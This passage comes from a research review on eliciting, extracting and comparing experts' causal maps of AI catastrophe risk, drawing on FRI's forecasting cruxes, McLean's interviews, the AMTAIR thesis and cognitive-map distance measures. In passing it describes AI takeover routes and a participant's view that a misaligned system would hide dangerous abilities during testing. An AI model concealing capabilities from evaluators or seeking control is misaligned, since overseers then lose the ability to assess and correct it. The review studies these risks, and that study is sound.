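FRI calculated VOD for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. Counting a ten-minute version of the same question, the METR crux was the best convergent crux for 49 of them. The runner-up was best for only seven. The table gives medians for some of the questions:

| Question, by 2030 unless stated | VOI for concerned, % of maximum | VOI for sceptics, % of maximum | Share of disagreement closed |
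|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 1.35 | 0.90 | 5.35% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 2.04 | 0.00 | 2.11% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 0.43 | 1.15 | 0.57% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 0.29 | 0.00 | −1.64% |
| World output grows at least 15% in a year, by 2070 | 8.93 | 0.02 | −5.34% |
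| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43 | 0.00 | −10.33% |

Each camp's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants would become much less worried if the alignment researchers did, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their views at all. One of them, Gus, said of the researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me".

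Some popular topics turned out not to be cruxes. For example, the median person in each camp would learn nothing from whether the US economy grows by 4 percent a year or whether the government requires testing of AI systems before release.

### One list, several stories

The common list let the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compare any two participants on any question. The list also showed that the same event could move participants' estimates in opposite directions, which separate trees would probably have hidden. If world output grew by 15 percent in a year, ten participants would be more worried, eight would be less worried, and four would not change their estimates. FRI's *adversarial-collab* makes the forecasts and code public.

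Two of the concerned participants show why. Vincent put the chance of catastrophe at 60 percent with such growth and 14 percent without it, reasoning that AI that can transform the economy probably has much in common with AI that can destroy the world. Stella put it at 1 percent with the growth and 20 percent without it. She reasoned that people would have to control very powerful AI to get that growth, partly because the question excluded output from AI outside human control. The disagreement is structural, since Vincent took growth as a sign of danger and Stella took it as a sign of human control. But the list records only their different numbers, and FRI needed their written explanations to see the reason.

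The list also left out how the events relate to one another. FRI did not ask how likely a catastrophe would be if several of the events happened together, so nobody can add up the shares in the table to see how much disagreement would remain in 2030. Evidence that AI can replicate itself would make it more likely that AI will write and release new AI software unasked, but the list had no arrow between the two.

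People given the same question did not always picture the same event, either. The forecast of one concerned participant, Ume, would drop from 60 to 3 percent if METR found the three abilities. Ume thought a misaligned system clever enough to have them would probably not reveal them in a test, so a system that did was probably aligned. A sceptic, James, thought a "yes" might mean the abilities were only barely present. Outside the study, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found the conditions confusing and thought one version was much harder than the rest for models that need specialised hardware. Better wording could help, but people who expect AI to be dangerous will probably still imagine a more alarming "yes" than people who do not.

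### Forecasting on the other person's tree

In *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, Hickman and Agrawal argue that a shared list of questions can miss the source of a dispute because people often think in different basic concepts, or "primitives." They cite the adversarial collaboration, which Hickman co-authored, as an example of comparing people through one set of questions.

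In their illustration, Arjun thinks in terms of "institutional competence", which covers how governments would handle many situations. Bernice has a separate idea of how well a government would handle each crisis. Two questions that seem almost identical to Arjun can therefore both be essential to Bernice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe happens only if a government mishandles two AI emergencies. Arjun and Bernice both give a 0.3 chance of failure in each emergency. Arjun thinks a government incompetent enough to fail once will fail both times, so his probability of catastrophe is also 0.3. Bernice treats the two failures as independent, so hers is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A common list would record the same probabilities of failure for both of them. It would also show that one failure would worry Arjun more than Bernice, but not that he worries more because he expects the second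 failure to follow.

Hickman and Agrawal suggest that each person forecast on the other's tree. On Bernice's tree, Arjun would estimate how likely the second failure is after the first, and he would write 1 where she wrote 0.3. They could then see that they disagree about the correlation between the failures rather than about either emergency. Bernice might be unable to give a single probability for the competence node on Arjun's tree, which would also be informative. Either of them might find an event on the other's tree that they had never considered.

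Filling in an opponent's tree is a promising way to make a disagreement clearer, but Hickman and Agrawal's small trial at Manifest 2023, the conference session on same-sex marriage described earlier, did not test it. That trial tested whether people and a language model could write informative questions.

Swapping trees would also take time. At an hour per question, a four-question tree would take four hours, and filling in the trees of all 11 opponents would take 44 hours, more than the median concerned participant spent on the whole project. Having a few well-matched pairs swap trees would be more practical.

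### Numbers, structure or outlook

The camps disagreed about the probabilities. The median sceptic gave the METR finding a 1 percent chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25 percent. For 15 percent growth by 2070, the median was 2 percent among sceptics and 43 percent among concerned participants, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both camps expected AI to outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 (90 percent for sceptics, 88 percent for concerned). But the median sceptic did not expect AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the median concerned participant expected it in 2045. FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, namely extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being:

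| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The totals are close partly because the category is so broad. The two camps' median forecasts that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 were much further apart, at 12 percent and 0.02 percent.

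The camps also seem to structure the problem differently. Teshi, a concerned participant, observed that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people list the things that must go right for it to survive. If extinction needs four failures, each with a probability of 0.5 given the earlier ones, its probability is about 6 percent. If survival instead needs three successes, each with a probability of 0.8, the probability of extinction is about 49 percent. None of the individual probabilities looks extreme, so the difference comes mostly from whether a forecaster lists the steps to extinction or the steps to survival.

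The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found that each camp could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their disagreement. But a reader of FRI's announcement noticed that the sceptics' summary omitted the first argument on the concerned camp's own list, that survival needs many successes.

Rosenberg and colleagues think the two camps also differ in general outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader objected that this is only a general outlook if the concerned participants reason the same way about other subjects. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory. Both points seem right, and the study can't show whether the difference extends beyond AI because it covered only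 AI. Nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters and none of the concerned participants were, so training and outlook are also hard to separate.

The small effect of the cruxes is weaker evidence for a clash of outlooks than it might seem. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent cannot, without contradicting themselves, give more than a 10 percent chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 percent. And resolving the cruxes by 2030 still leaves the following 70 years uncertain.

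Twenty-two people are enough to show that such disagreements exist, but not how common they are, especially since FRI chose them because they disagreed. To test the rankings, the team repeatedly resampled its participants. The concerned camp's top two questions, on growth and on the alignment researchers, held up well. The sceptics' top question beat each of the others in about 75 percent of samples, but much of the order below it was noise. Some answers were also unstable. When asked about two escalating AI disasters, the median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 37 percent in the ten-minute version and 17 percent in the hour-long one.

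*Why They Disagree* traced the wider debates mainly to differences in forecasts and causal models, and notes that its result agrees with this study's. It drew on arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast, so it usefully supports the finding with a different sample, but it does not test the cruxes themselves.

### What the answers could show

FRI has not announced a follow-up survey of the participants, and most of the questions run until 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answers to show which camp forecasts better over a few years, but they leave open how much that should count when judging the risk by 2100.

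The sceptics sometimes expected more of AI than the concerned camp did. The median sceptic gave a 20 percent chance that by 2030 AI would be responsible for solving an unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problem or the Collatz conjecture, compared with 10 percent for the median concerned participant. Neither camp thought the answer would matter much for the risk of catastrophe, though.

Some answers would probably widen the gap between the two camps. If fewer than three of the five alignment researchers halve their estimates by 2030, Riley, who is concerned, would go from 30 to about 34 percent, while Claire, a sceptic, would stay at one in a billion.

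## Maps extracted from interviews and written arguments

Some researchers start with explanations like Vincent's and Stella's instead of forecasts. The expert talks or writes freely, and another person or a language model turns the explanation into a map. Experts can describe any route to catastrophe without learning a notation, but they don't choose the nodes or draw the arrows themselves.

### Seventeen accounts of catastrophe

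Euan McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean thought a literature-based project such as MTAIR would miss opinions that people shared only over lunch.

McLean asked what the first human-level AI would look like and when it would arrive. He then asked whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, how that would most likely happen, and how probable it was. The remaining questions covered how the safety community might prevent one, which research would help most, and what mistakes the community had made. He asked people to give their own views rather than defer to others. He changed the questions gradually and did not always word them the same way.

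| Route to catastrophe | Who described or disputed it |
|---|---|
| A misaligned AI takes control | Seven people accepted this to some degree and two explicitly disagreed |
| An AI takes over because a human asked it to | Alex Turner, who doubted that AI would do so on its own |
| AI concentrates wealth and power permanently | Nora Belrose, who gave it about 5 percent, against 1 percent for a takeover |
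| People stop trusting institutions that rely on AI | Gillian Hadfield |
| An AI-run economy leaves people with no say | Daniel Filan |
| A complicated chain that no simple story captures | Four people leaned strongly this way |

The experts also disagreed about earlier steps. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble existing language models, with some changes, while four leaned towards something quite different. Four thought AI would probably improve very quickly once it could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely.

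These counts don't add up to 17 because McLean did not raise every topic with everyone. He warns that people who did not mention a view may still hold it, so on a map drawn from these interviews, a missing arrow could mean that the subject never came up. The sample also left out some views, because everyone in it was at least somewhat persuaded that AI poses an existential risk, and nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential group that many interviewees criticised.

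### From one answer to a diagram

Hadfield's answer looks easy to turn into a causal map, although McLean did not draw any. In Hadfield's scenario, AI becomes part of systems such as banking and law, but people cannot trust it to follow social and legal rules. They lose confidence in the institutions that use it, the institutions break down, and the economy collapses, after which recovery is hard or impossible.

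A mapper would still have to make several decisions. Hadfield compares the loss of trust to a bank run, in which fear weakens the bank and the bank's weakness spreads more fear. A Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so the mapper would have to leave out part of this one. The mapper would also have to decide whether the collapse is itself the catastrophe or whether failure to recover is a separate step. With an invented 10 percent chance of collapse and a 30 percent chance of never recovering from it, the probability of catastrophe would be 10 percent in the first case and 3 percent in the second. Because the question was about the *most likely* route, Hadfield may believe in others that the map would leave out.

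Combining two people's answers raises another problem. Belrose favours open-source AI because it spreads power more widely, which would be a minus arrow from open release to inequality. Another interviewee worried most about people misusing open-source models, which would be a plus arrow from open release to catastrophe. Both arrows fit on one map, but the interviews don't show whether either person would accept the other's arrow.

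Even in his own summary, McLean had to guess at some views. For a chart of how many major breakthroughs remain before human-level AI, he asked some people directly and inferred others' answers from "the vibe of the conversation". Many participants commented on early drafts, which is a useful check, but an expert can approve a paragraph about trust and institutions without noticing that it leaves the loop open to interpretation.

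### Carlsmith's argument in two passes

Valentin Meyer's master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents AMTAIR, software that uses a language model to turn a written argument into a Bayesian network. The chapter *AMTAIR* demonstrates the software on Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI.

In the first pass, the model reads the document, lists the variables, and places each cause under its effect in an indented outline. Meyer instructs it to keep the author's terms and leave no loops. For Carlsmith's argument, this produced 23 nodes and 29 arrows, a much more detailed structure than his chain of six propositions. One node, the decision to deploy AI systems that may be misaligned, has two incoming arrows, one from the incentives to build such systems and one from whether the AI deceives people.

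A person can correct this outline before the second pass, when the software writes a question for every probability the network needs. A yes-or-no node with two yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of four combinations, and one with three causes needs eight. Carlsmith's map led to more than 100 questions. For the deployment decision, the model gave these answers:

| Incentives to build | AI deceives people | Probability of deployment |
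|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | 0.90 |
| Strong | No | 0.75 |
| Weak | Yes | 0.60 |
| Weak | No | 0.30 |

The software then assembles the network and draws an interactive diagram.

Meyer writes that the model used Carlsmith's estimates where it could and inferred the rest. The model probably supplied most of the numbers, since a chain of six propositions cannot provide answers to 100 questions. The printed prompt for the second pass also contains an instruction to "estimate" the probabilities, and it includes the questions and the outline but not Carlsmith's text. Unless the model still had the text from the first pass, it had only the outline and its training to draw on.

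The network's probabilities are also inconsistent. It lists a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe, which matches Carlsmith's own figure. But it also lists a 20.8 percent chance that humanity loses power to AI, a 95 percent chance of catastrophe if that happens, and no chance otherwise. Together these imply about a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. The diagram shows readers the 5 percent figure rather than the one implied by the tables behind it.

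This affects the policy example, in which mandatory safety certification lowers the risk from about 5 percent to about 1.2 percent. If the risk started at 20 percent, the same proportional cut would leave it at almost 5 percent, close to the example's risk before certification.

A simpler example in the chapter has a similar mistake. It turns three sentences about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass into a network with a 0.2 chance of rain, a figure not found in the sentences. The statement that people "usually" don't run the sprinkler in the rain becomes a 0.01 chance that they do. The tables imply a 0.322 chance that the sprinkler is on and a 0.453 chance that the grass is wet, but the network lists 0.448 for the sprinkler and 0.322 for the grass, so the two figures appear to have been swapped. Meyer considers the example coherent because each pair of probabilities adds up to 1, but that check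 cannot detect this kind of error. Software could easily detect it by recalculating every listed probability from the tables.

### Errors and accuracy

In *Prompt Engineering*, an appendix to the thesis, Meyer describes other errors. With early prompts, the model invented nodes to complete an argument and confused causes with reasons for believing a claim. Later prompts reduced these errors. Under the final prompt, the model must make the author's implicit causal structure explicit, which is hard to do without sometimes adding a link the author does not believe in.

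The model can also miss links. In the *Discussion* chapter, Meyer gives the example of a sentence saying that existing methods might align AI, but that economic pressure makes technical solutions insufficient. The software might record a claim about alignment and a claim about economics without connecting them.

To see how much human readers agree, Meyer had two people independently map the same texts by hand. One text was a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how near-term AI could add to existential risk. According to the appendix *The Validation Frontier*, the two readers' maps overlapped by roughly 85 percent on the main causal links and 70 percent on the nodes. Their probability estimates had a correlation of only about 0.6, and some were 30 percentage points apart. Meyer suggests that reasonable readers could take "may intensify", said of AI's effect on cyber warfare, to mean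 a probability anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7.

Two readers can agree on a map that is wrong. The hand-drawn map in *Bucknall Case Study* has an arrow from compromised political decisions to near-term AI, although the node's description is that AI compromises those decisions. "Near-term AI" seems to have been a heading for several risks, as in an ordinary outline, but in this notation anything indented under it is one of its causes. Calculations using the network would show no change in nuclear risk from restricting near-term AI, because the map's path to nuclear war does not pass through that node.

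Meyer reports that the software scored 0.75 to 0.80 on structure for well-organised arguments, using a measure that falls if the software invents or misses links. Its probabilities were within 0.15 of expert estimates in 70 percent of cases. These figures are hard to interpret because Meyer does not give the number of texts or links tested, and the main chapter describes comprehensive validation as future work. The Bucknall appendix discusses how the software would handle that paper but does not compare the software's map with the hand-drawn one.

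Errors of 0.15 can also compound across steps. Suppose an author calls each of six steps "likely", meaning a probability of 0.6 given the earlier steps, so the probability of all six is 4.7 percent. If the model's estimate for each step is 0.15 too high, the result is 17.8 percent, and if each is 0.15 too low, the result is 0.8 percent.

### Tests outside AI risk

Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich (2025), in *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?*, tested language models on a subject where their answers could be checked against data. They used ten variables from a 400-row dataset on sleep, health and lifestyle. One model, either GPT-4o or Claude, proposed causal links with the help of statistical results, and the other checked them for mistakes. The second model confirmed ten of the 12 links and suggested missing causes, such as depression and income. When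 the models proposed that two variables influenced each other, the researchers chose one direction to avoid a loop. They took the probabilities from the data.

In a statistical test, 11 of the 12 links in the final map were significant. But the same test gave a significant result for a link from occupation to age in a map that an algorithm had built from the data alone. A person's occupation can't change their age, so a significant result shows that two variables are related but not which one causes the other.

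The researchers also compared average uncertainty across the nodes, which was 1.42 for the language models' network and 1.48 for both the algorithm's network and one drawn by people. They take the slightly lower score as a sign of a better model, but a network can have low uncertainty and still be wrong. The human mappers were also a weak comparison, since the paper describes them as experts with limited knowledge. No such dataset exists for AI catastrophe, so a researcher could not run even these tests on that subject.

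Causal Map (2025), a company that makes mapping software, tested a task closer to extracting an expert's map. It used GPT-4 to find causal claims in about 15 pages of interviews about an agriculture and nutrition programme. Each link meant only that an interviewee had claimed it, and came with a quotation. Without a list of standard labels, the model found 180 links. Human raters judged 84 percent of them fully correct, meaning that the model had found a real causal claim with the right cause, effect and direction. When given some of the labels that human analysts had used, it found 172 links, of which 87 percent were fully correct.

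That is a good result, though the sample was small and the ratings informal. The researchers could not say how many links the model had missed, because people divide the same story into different numbers of links. They had also told the model to ignore hypothetical statements. Almost everything an expert says about an AI catastrophe is hypothetical, so the task would be harder and the 84 percent figure may not hold there.

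Some of the same researchers have also automated the interview. *A workflow for collecting and understanding stories at scale* (Powell, Caldas Cabral and Mishan) describes an AI interviewer followed by automated mapping, so an evaluator does not need a theory in advance. Cabral, Copestake and Powell (2025) tried a similar process with doctoral students at the University of Bath. For AI risk, an AI interviewer could ask every expert about every earlier step, which would fill many of the gaps in McLean's counts. But its follow-up questions could also suggest routes that the expert had not considered.

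Other projects use language models to draft causal maps. CECAN's *LLMs for systems mapping* (2025) is guidance for policy analysts on using them to extract pairs of causes and effects from documents for preliminary maps. Rahul et al. (2026) go further by asking a panel of AI agents with different personas, rather than people, for the probabilities in a Bayesian network. They remove the most extreme answers before averaging.

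Removing extreme answers does not help if all the personas share a bias, such as a language model's default estimate of AI risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that models give about 10 percent when asked to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A model that fills gaps in a sceptic's argument could therefore make the sceptic look more worried. Asking the model to rate its confidence may not help either. *Unterstützung des Modellierungsprozesses von Bayes'schen Netzwerken durch Large Language Models*, a thesis on modelling Bayesian networks with language models, found that the models were up to 78 percent accurate at judging how one event affects the probability of another, but their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right.

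The models in the 2025 tests are well behind those of late 2026, which would probably make fewer reading errors. But even a better model cannot recover a belief the author never expressed.

### A review of the written threat models

In 2026, the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute were reviewing the literature on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Solving the Right Problem* defines a threat model as the causal mechanisms and pathways that lead to such an outcome. The team wanted to know which threat models exist and how people have classified them. They started with academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research, and asked experts to suggest anything missing, including blog posts. The review includes only documents that develop their own threat model or classification.

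The Observatory's spring 2026 post *Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment* contrasts three examples: an AI that improves itself and takes over, Paul Christiano's more gradual accounts of failure, and the gradual disempowerment of humanity. After the review, the team wants to work towards agreement on the main pathways and cruxes, and then ask which safety measures suit each threat model. In May 2026, the project's website was still inviting submissions and had no results.

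The review should find routes that a single team would forget, and asking experts for missing documents is a sensible precaution. But it will miss the unwritten views that McLean was looking for. The classification could also hide the structural disagreement that the project is meant to resolve, if the team puts two documents in one category because both describe "loss of control" even though they give different causes.

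### Showing the map to its author

Meyer estimates in *Context and Theoretical Foundations* that each MTAIR model took 200 to 400 hours of expert time. The two people who mapped the Bucknall paper needed four to six hours each, and Meyer says the software processed it in under two minutes. At that speed, mapping hundreds of arguments is practical, but the software mostly saves the mapper's time. If Carlsmith spent one minute on each of the 29 arrows and more than 100 probabilities in his map, checking it would take him over two hours, longer than one of FRI's interviews. He is the obvious person to check the map, but Meyer's checks relied on other readers.

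Checking only the arrows would take about half an hour and would catch the errors that matter most. A quotation beside each arrow, as in Causal Map's method, would let the author see at once which arrows came from the text and which the model had added. The author should also see what the map implies. Carlsmith, for example, would probably object to a network that put the risk at 20 percent when he had written 5 percent.

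Asking the author whether the map looks right is a weaker test, because people may accept a plausible arrow they had never thought of. Researchers could adapt the test that Murray and colleagues used on their cybersecurity reviewer by planting a few false arrows and removing a few real ones. If the author finds most of these changes, their approval of the rest is stronger evidence that the map is right. The author could instead draw a rough map before seeing the extracted one, which would also show what the text left out.

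Some corrections will reflect a change of mind rather than the extractor's mistake. McLean usually took one to four months to write up an interview, and in one case a year, and he notes that people may have changed their minds in the meantime. An author who deletes an arrow should therefore say whether they ever believed in it.

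## Measuring how far two maps differ

Once two experts have corrected their maps, the obvious way to compare the maps is to count the arrows that match. The result depends on which arrows are counted, even when the maps are very small.

Suppose A is a race between AI developers, B is short safety testing, C is a misaligned system in use, and D is catastrophe. Map 1 has the arrows A → B and B → D. Map 2 has the arrows A → B, B → C and C → D.

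Four concepts allow 4 × 3 = 12 arrows. The maps look close because they differ on only three of these. But neither person drew eight of the nine arrows on which the maps agree. If we count only the four arrows that at least one person drew, the maps look far apart, since they share only A → B.

The two people may not disagree. The person who drew Map 1 may think that short testing is dangerous because it lets misaligned systems through, and may have left out that step. Adding C to Map 1 would then make the maps identical. But that person might instead mean that untested systems will help terrorists, in which case B → D is a separate route and the disagreement is structural. No formula can tell these cases apart, so someone has to ask the person who drew Map 1 which one they meant.

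### A pool of concepts and a long list of pairs

In 1995, the management researchers Lívia Markóczy and Jeff Goldberg published a procedure that gives everyone a common vocabulary. Galavan (2005), in *Exploring the belief systems of senior managers*, describes its four steps:

1. The researchers build a pool of concepts from interviews, the literature and pilot studies.
2. Each participant selects a fixed number of concepts from the pool.
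3. For every pair of selected concepts, the participant says whether one influences the other, whether the influence is positive or negative, and whether it is weak, moderate or strong.
4. The researchers calculate the distances between the maps.

The researchers therefore choose the vocabulary, while the participants choose their nodes from it, decide on the arrows and supply the numbers.

Having each person map only a selection of concepts keeps the number of questions manageable. *Comparative Causal Mapping and CMAP3 Software in Qualitative Studies* (Laukkanen, 2012) reports that studies of this kind typically use a pool of 45 to 55 concepts, from which each person picks 10 to 12. Someone with 12 concepts has to answer 12 × 11 = 132 questions about whether one concept influences another, plus questions about the sign and strength of each arrow. Covering a whole pool of 50 would take 2,450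 questions about influence alone.

The drawback is that people may pick different concepts. If two people each chose 10 concepts at random from a pool of 50, they would have two in common on average. Each would answer 90 questions about influence, but two shared concepts would give them only two questions in common. Real choices overlap more, because some concepts seem important to almost everyone, but the distance between two maps can still depend heavily on pairs that only one person considered.

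Markóczy used the method to find out who thought alike in five Hungarian companies that western firms had recently acquired. Markóczy (2000), *National Culture and Strategic Change in Belief Formation*, reports that working in the part of the company that the restructuring favoured had a greater effect on people's beliefs than all other individual characteristics, including nationality. In a later essay, *From demography to cognitive measurements. A personal journey*, Markóczy recalls that characteristics such as nationality had only an extremely weak relationship with beliefs.

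Galavan suspects that the procedure may explain some of the weak results. The concepts people choose show what they consider important, and the links they draw show what they think causes what, but the distance measure combines the two. Two managers with the same causal beliefs could therefore have maps that measure as far apart because they picked different concepts. Markóczy defends the method by noting that it consistently found the strong effect of belonging to the favoured area, so it was measuring something. This defence is reasonable, but it does not show whether those people shared causal beliefs or only priorities.

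To avoid this problem, Galavan gave every manager the same list. He also asked whether managers could influence each link, since a person can believe that the moon causes the tides without believing that anyone can change this. A similar question would be useful for AI risk, because two experts could draw the same arrow from racing to shorter safety testing but disagree about whether governments can do anything about it.

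### Concepts that only one person uses

In *Measuring Differences Between Cognitive Maps*, Langfield-Smith and Wirth (1992) proposed measures for comparing different people's maps and tracking changes in one person's beliefs. One of their formulas, which Markóczy and Goldberg later generalised, applies to arrows with strengths from −3 to 3.

If both people use both concepts in a pair, the formula takes the difference between their strengths, which can be as large as 6. An arrow to or from a concept that only one person uses counts as 1, however strong it is. This makes some sense, because the other person never rated that pair. The formula then divides the sum of the differences by the largest sum possible:

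distance = sum of differences / [6c(c − 1) + 2c(u₁ + u₂) + u₁(u₁ − 1) + u₂(u₂ − 1)]

Here c is the number of shared concepts, u₁ is the number that appear only on the first map, and u₂ is the number that appear only on the second. A distance of 0 means the maps are identical.

In the example, c is 3, u₁ is 0 and u₂ is 1, so the largest possible sum is 36 + 6 = 42. If every arrow is strong and positive, B → D contributes 3 because only Map 1 has it, and the two arrows that touch C contribute 1 each. The distance is therefore 5/42, or about 0.12.

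Markóczy and Goldberg's version lets the analyst choose how to treat C. The analyst can ignore it, count the arrows that touch it, or count every pair that includes it, on the grounds that one person thought about those pairs and the other did not. Together with the two simple counts, that makes five answers for the same two maps:

| What the analyst counts | Difference | Largest possible | Distance |
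|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths, ignoring C | 3 | 36 | 0.08 |
| Strengths, plus 1 for each arrow that touches C | 5 | 42 | 0.12 |
| Strengths, plus 1 for each pair that includes C | 9 | 42 | 0.21 |
| Arrows that differ, out of all possible arrows | 3 | 12 | 0.25 |
| Arrows that differ, out of arrows that someone drew | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

None of these is wrong, but a distance means little unless the researcher also reports how they calculated it. The figures are low partly because the maximum is very hard to reach. Two people would have a distance of 1 only if they linked every pair of shared concepts as strongly as possible and with opposite signs.

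The choice matters even more when people share few concepts. For the two people who picked 10 concepts each and shared two, the largest possible sum is 188, and arrows between the shared concepts account for only 12 of it. The distance between their maps would therefore mostly reflect how many arrows each person drew to or from concepts the other had not chosen.

If concepts that appear in only one of the two maps are ignored, two experts who contradict each other can both be at distance zero from a third. This can happen when each shares only a few concepts with the third expert and agrees with that person about them. Galavan notes that the general formula violates the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points cannot exceed the distance through a third point. This makes it risky to plot experts as points on a chart and infer alliances from their positions.

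Strength ratings may also not be comparable between people. One person may call most influences strong while another reserves the word for extreme cases, and the formula counts this as disagreement. Laukkanen doubts that strengths are always a valid basis for comparison and thinks signs are often too obvious to distinguish people. The point about signs may hold for managers, but it seems less convincing for AI risk, because McLean's interviewees had contrasting views of open-source AI.

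### Close maps with opposite conclusions

Some differences between maps matter much more than others. In *Detecting and measuring crucial differences between cognitive maps*, Septer, Dijkstra and Stokman (2012) studied the merger of two Dutch inspection agencies in 2006. They asked 94 employees to rate the same 22 links between the merger, intermediate factors such as new tasks and IT systems, and goals such as productivity. Ratings ran from −3 to 3, with 0 meaning no effect.

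They then calculated what each employee should expect from the merger. For each indirect path, they multiplied the strengths and divided by 3 for every link after the first, which keeps the result between −3 and 3. One employee thought the merger would reduce their responsibility (−2), responsibility helps collaboration (2), and collaboration helps productivity (2). This path scores (−2 × 2 × 2) / 9, or about −0.9. Averaging all ten possible paths to productivity, including four that the employee's answers ruled out, gives about −0.6. The employee's direct answer about productivity was −1. Across the 94 employees, the combined score for all the goals correlated strongly with their attitudes to the merger.

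The same calculation works for the race example. With strong, positive arrows, the path from A to D scores (3 × 3) / 3 = 3 on Map 1 and (3 × 3 × 3) / 9 = 3 on Map 2, so the step missing from Map 1 doesn't change the score. Suppose the author of Map 3 uses the same concepts as the author of Map 1, but thinks that racing makes developers test *more*, because they would lose their lead after a public failure. The path scores −3 on Map 3.

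| Comparison | Distance | Effect of racing on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1 and Map 2 | 0.12 | 3 and 3 |
| Map 1 and Map 3 | 0.17 | 3 and −3 |

The distances are similar, but the experts who drew Maps 1 and 2 would both want to slow the race, while the expert who drew Map 3 would not.

A missing step can still distort path scores. If every arrow has a moderate strength of 2, the path scores 1.33 on Map 1 and 0.89 on Map 2, so the person who explained the mechanism more fully would seem to expect a smaller effect.

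Septer and colleagues also looked for the links on which agreement would most reduce the differences in attitude. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly searched for questions whose answers would bring two camps together, but its questions were about future events rather than links in people's reasoning. Septer and colleagues' method could be a good way to find what two AI experts should discuss first. But the calculation assumes that the map has no loops and that everyone has rated the same links, so an expert who worries about a route outside the 22 links couldn't include it.

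### Matching labels or supplying them

Experts can use their own words instead of a common pool, but then an analyst has to decide which words mean the same thing. *Comparative Cause Mapping of Organizational Cognitions* (1994) introduced Laukkanen's method, which starts with interviews. The researcher records each person's expressions, sorts them into broad provisional groups and then divides these into standard terms. Software replaces the original words with the standard terms and shows which people used each term and arrow.

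These decisions can determine the result. Suppose one expert draws Map 2, and another draws the same map but writes "AI that deceives its testers" where the first wrote "misaligned system in use". If the analyst treats the two labels as the same concept, the maps are identical. If not, the two maps contain five distinct arrows and share only one. The analyst could defend either decision, since a deceptive system is misaligned but not every misaligned system is deceptive.

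Laukkanen therefore recommends keeping a record that links each standard term to the original words, asking the interviewees for feedback, and using a second coder. Laukkanen also warns that existing documents are a poor basis for comparison, since their authors did not all answer the same questions. Maps extracted from essays about AI have this problem, because one author may discuss deception at length while another may take it for granted.

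A common pool of concepts removes the need to match labels, but it brings back part of the fixed structure. People may not add concepts even when they are free to. Zhang and Jetter (2016), in *Understanding Risk Perception Using Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, gave 14 engineering students 15 starting concepts about wildfires, such as the amount of fuel in a forest and the number of fires. The students chose the arrows and marked each as 1 or −1. They could also add concepts, but they hardly did.

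The students were not wildfire experts, and they were given a table with a row and column for each of the 15 concepts, which may have discouraged additions. Experts would probably add more. Still, the study gives a slight reason to doubt that a list with a space marked "other" draws out people's own concepts as well as letting them start from scratch.

The questions also affect which links people report. According to Laukkanen, when Hodgkinson and colleagues had the same people use both methods, pairwise questions produced about five times as many links as freehand drawing. In Laukkanen's own research, the pairwise method also produced more links running in both directions, many of them spurious. Freehand drawing and interviews produced maps of similar density, and interviews brought out more concepts than a pool did, some of them different. Researchers should therefore not compare a map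 from pairwise questions with one from an interview, because much of the distance could come from the method.

A pool works best when researchers already know a debate's main ideas and want to learn how common they are. Laukkanen suggests using one for established schools of thought whose beliefs fit into perhaps 10 to 20 concepts. The debate over whether AI will improve itself explosively may qualify, since the MTAIR team could summarise four positions in a short table.

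In *Aggregated Causal Maps*, Nadkarni and Nah try to combine the two approaches by using both individual and common concepts, without bringing the experts together. Researchers could also build the pool of concepts from a first round of free interviews, as Markóczy and Goldberg partly did. Neither approach helps much if people think in different basic concepts, as Hickman and Agrawal's Arjun and Bernice do.

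Markóczy later lost some enthusiasm for the method. It took 90 minutes of each participant's time, and some statistical tests for a later paper ran for days. Markóczy now thinks that a simple questionnaire can capture most of the beliefs mapping researchers look for, and that experiments are better for studying thoughts that people cannot easily report. This argument is strong when researchers know what to ask. A questionnaire about AI would be quicker than 132 questions about pairs of concepts, but it would also impose a fixed structure on the experts' answers.

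### Interviews beside an expert diagram

Researchers in risk communication often compare the public's beliefs with those of experts. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed the mental-models approach, which compares each interview with one reference map. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works.

The researchers first draw an influence diagram of the hazard with specialists. They then interview members of the public, starting with a broad request to talk about the subject and following up on whatever each person mentions. Coders match each person's statements to the diagram, noting which parts the person left out and which of their beliefs it doesn't include. The researchers then give a questionnaire to a larger group to estimate how common these beliefs are, and use the results to write and test a message about the risk.

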